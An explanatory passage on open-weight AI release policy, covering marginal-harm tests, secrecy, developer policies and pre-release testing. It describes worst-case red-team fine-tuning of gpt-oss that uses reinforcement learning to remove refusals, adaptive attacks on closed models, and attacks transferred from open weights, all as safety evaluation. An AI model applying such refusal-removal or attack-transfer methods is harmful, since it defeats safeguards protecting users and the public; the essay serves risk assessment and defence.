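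OpenAI warns in its model card that once the weights are released, it can't add protections or revoke anyone's access. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that release is irreversible and concludes that publishing weights indiscriminately isn't safe. It prefers to widen access in stages before publishing the weights, with options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers and early access for vetted defenders. The company also argues for openness in the same essay, so the practical disagreement is mostly about when to release.

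How long secrecy helps depends on what it is meant to prevent. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 AISI estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. A company that withholds a model to prevent misuse may therefore have only months before an open model can do the same things. But secrecy also keeps attackers from testing exploits privately on a copy of the model, and that protection lasts as long as the weights stay on the company's server.

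Hiding the weights has not made closed models robust, as the adaptive attacks on Gemini show. It does give the provider a chance to notice an attack and respond, but only if the provider monitors for attacks.

### What does a release add?

Developers who publish weights often justify it with a marginal-risk test, which compares the harm they expect with and without the release. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, the release adds little harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this added harm "differential harm" in its assessment of gpt-oss. OpenAI gave differential harm more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

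How much a new open model adds to the risk of exploits depends on the target. For attacks on closed models, it adds risk only to the extent that it is a better surrogate than those already available, or a usefully different one. For products that run on the new weights, attackers gain an exact copy they didn't have before. But if a company would otherwise have built on an older open model, attackers could have tested exploits privately on that model anyway, so the added risk is largest when the release draws companies away from closed models.

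A weakness of the test is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Ten releases in a row can each pass while making the best open model slightly more dangerous, and the total increase may be large. Thinking Machines Lab calls a finding that its Inkling model didn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether the model made existing capabilities easier to use.

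DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, published a policy in December 2026 that compares new models with existing ones and also sets fixed limits. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open one, but a model that matches or beats the best open one needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek can't publish its weights without documented evidence that the risk stays well below the company's red lines.

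Predictions of marginal harm are also hard to check. In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, had accidentally become open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities then appeared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. His argument is about hacking with models, where at least some of the harm is visible. Harm from attacks practised on a private copy of a model would be even harder to count.

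### What developers test before release

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, where it could use a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

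The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three, and OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for high risk. It was generally more capable in biology than other open models, though often only slightly. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rival models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. These results date from August 2025, and open models have become much stronger since.

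Other developers now run similar tests. Before releasing Inkling in 2026, Thinking Machines Lab ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst capabilities. DeepSeek's policy requires tests without the filters that protect its own website and API, because people who download the weights won't have those filters. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

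These tests measure what malicious users could do with the released model. None of the three developers seems to have tested whether attacks found on its open model also work on closed ones. OpenAI's model card has sections on jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, but its table of contents lists nothing on whether attacks transfer, even though OpenAI had its own closed models to test.

Before publishing a model's weights, a company could test at little expense how much the release would help people attack its closed models. It could search for attacks on the new model, try them on its closed models, and do the same with attacks from older open models. The difference in success rates would estimate what the release adds. The company could also measure how similarly its open and closed models represent text, and patch any weakness it found before releasing the weights. A low transfer rate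 would be only mildly reassuring, since transfer depends so much on how the attacker builds the attack.
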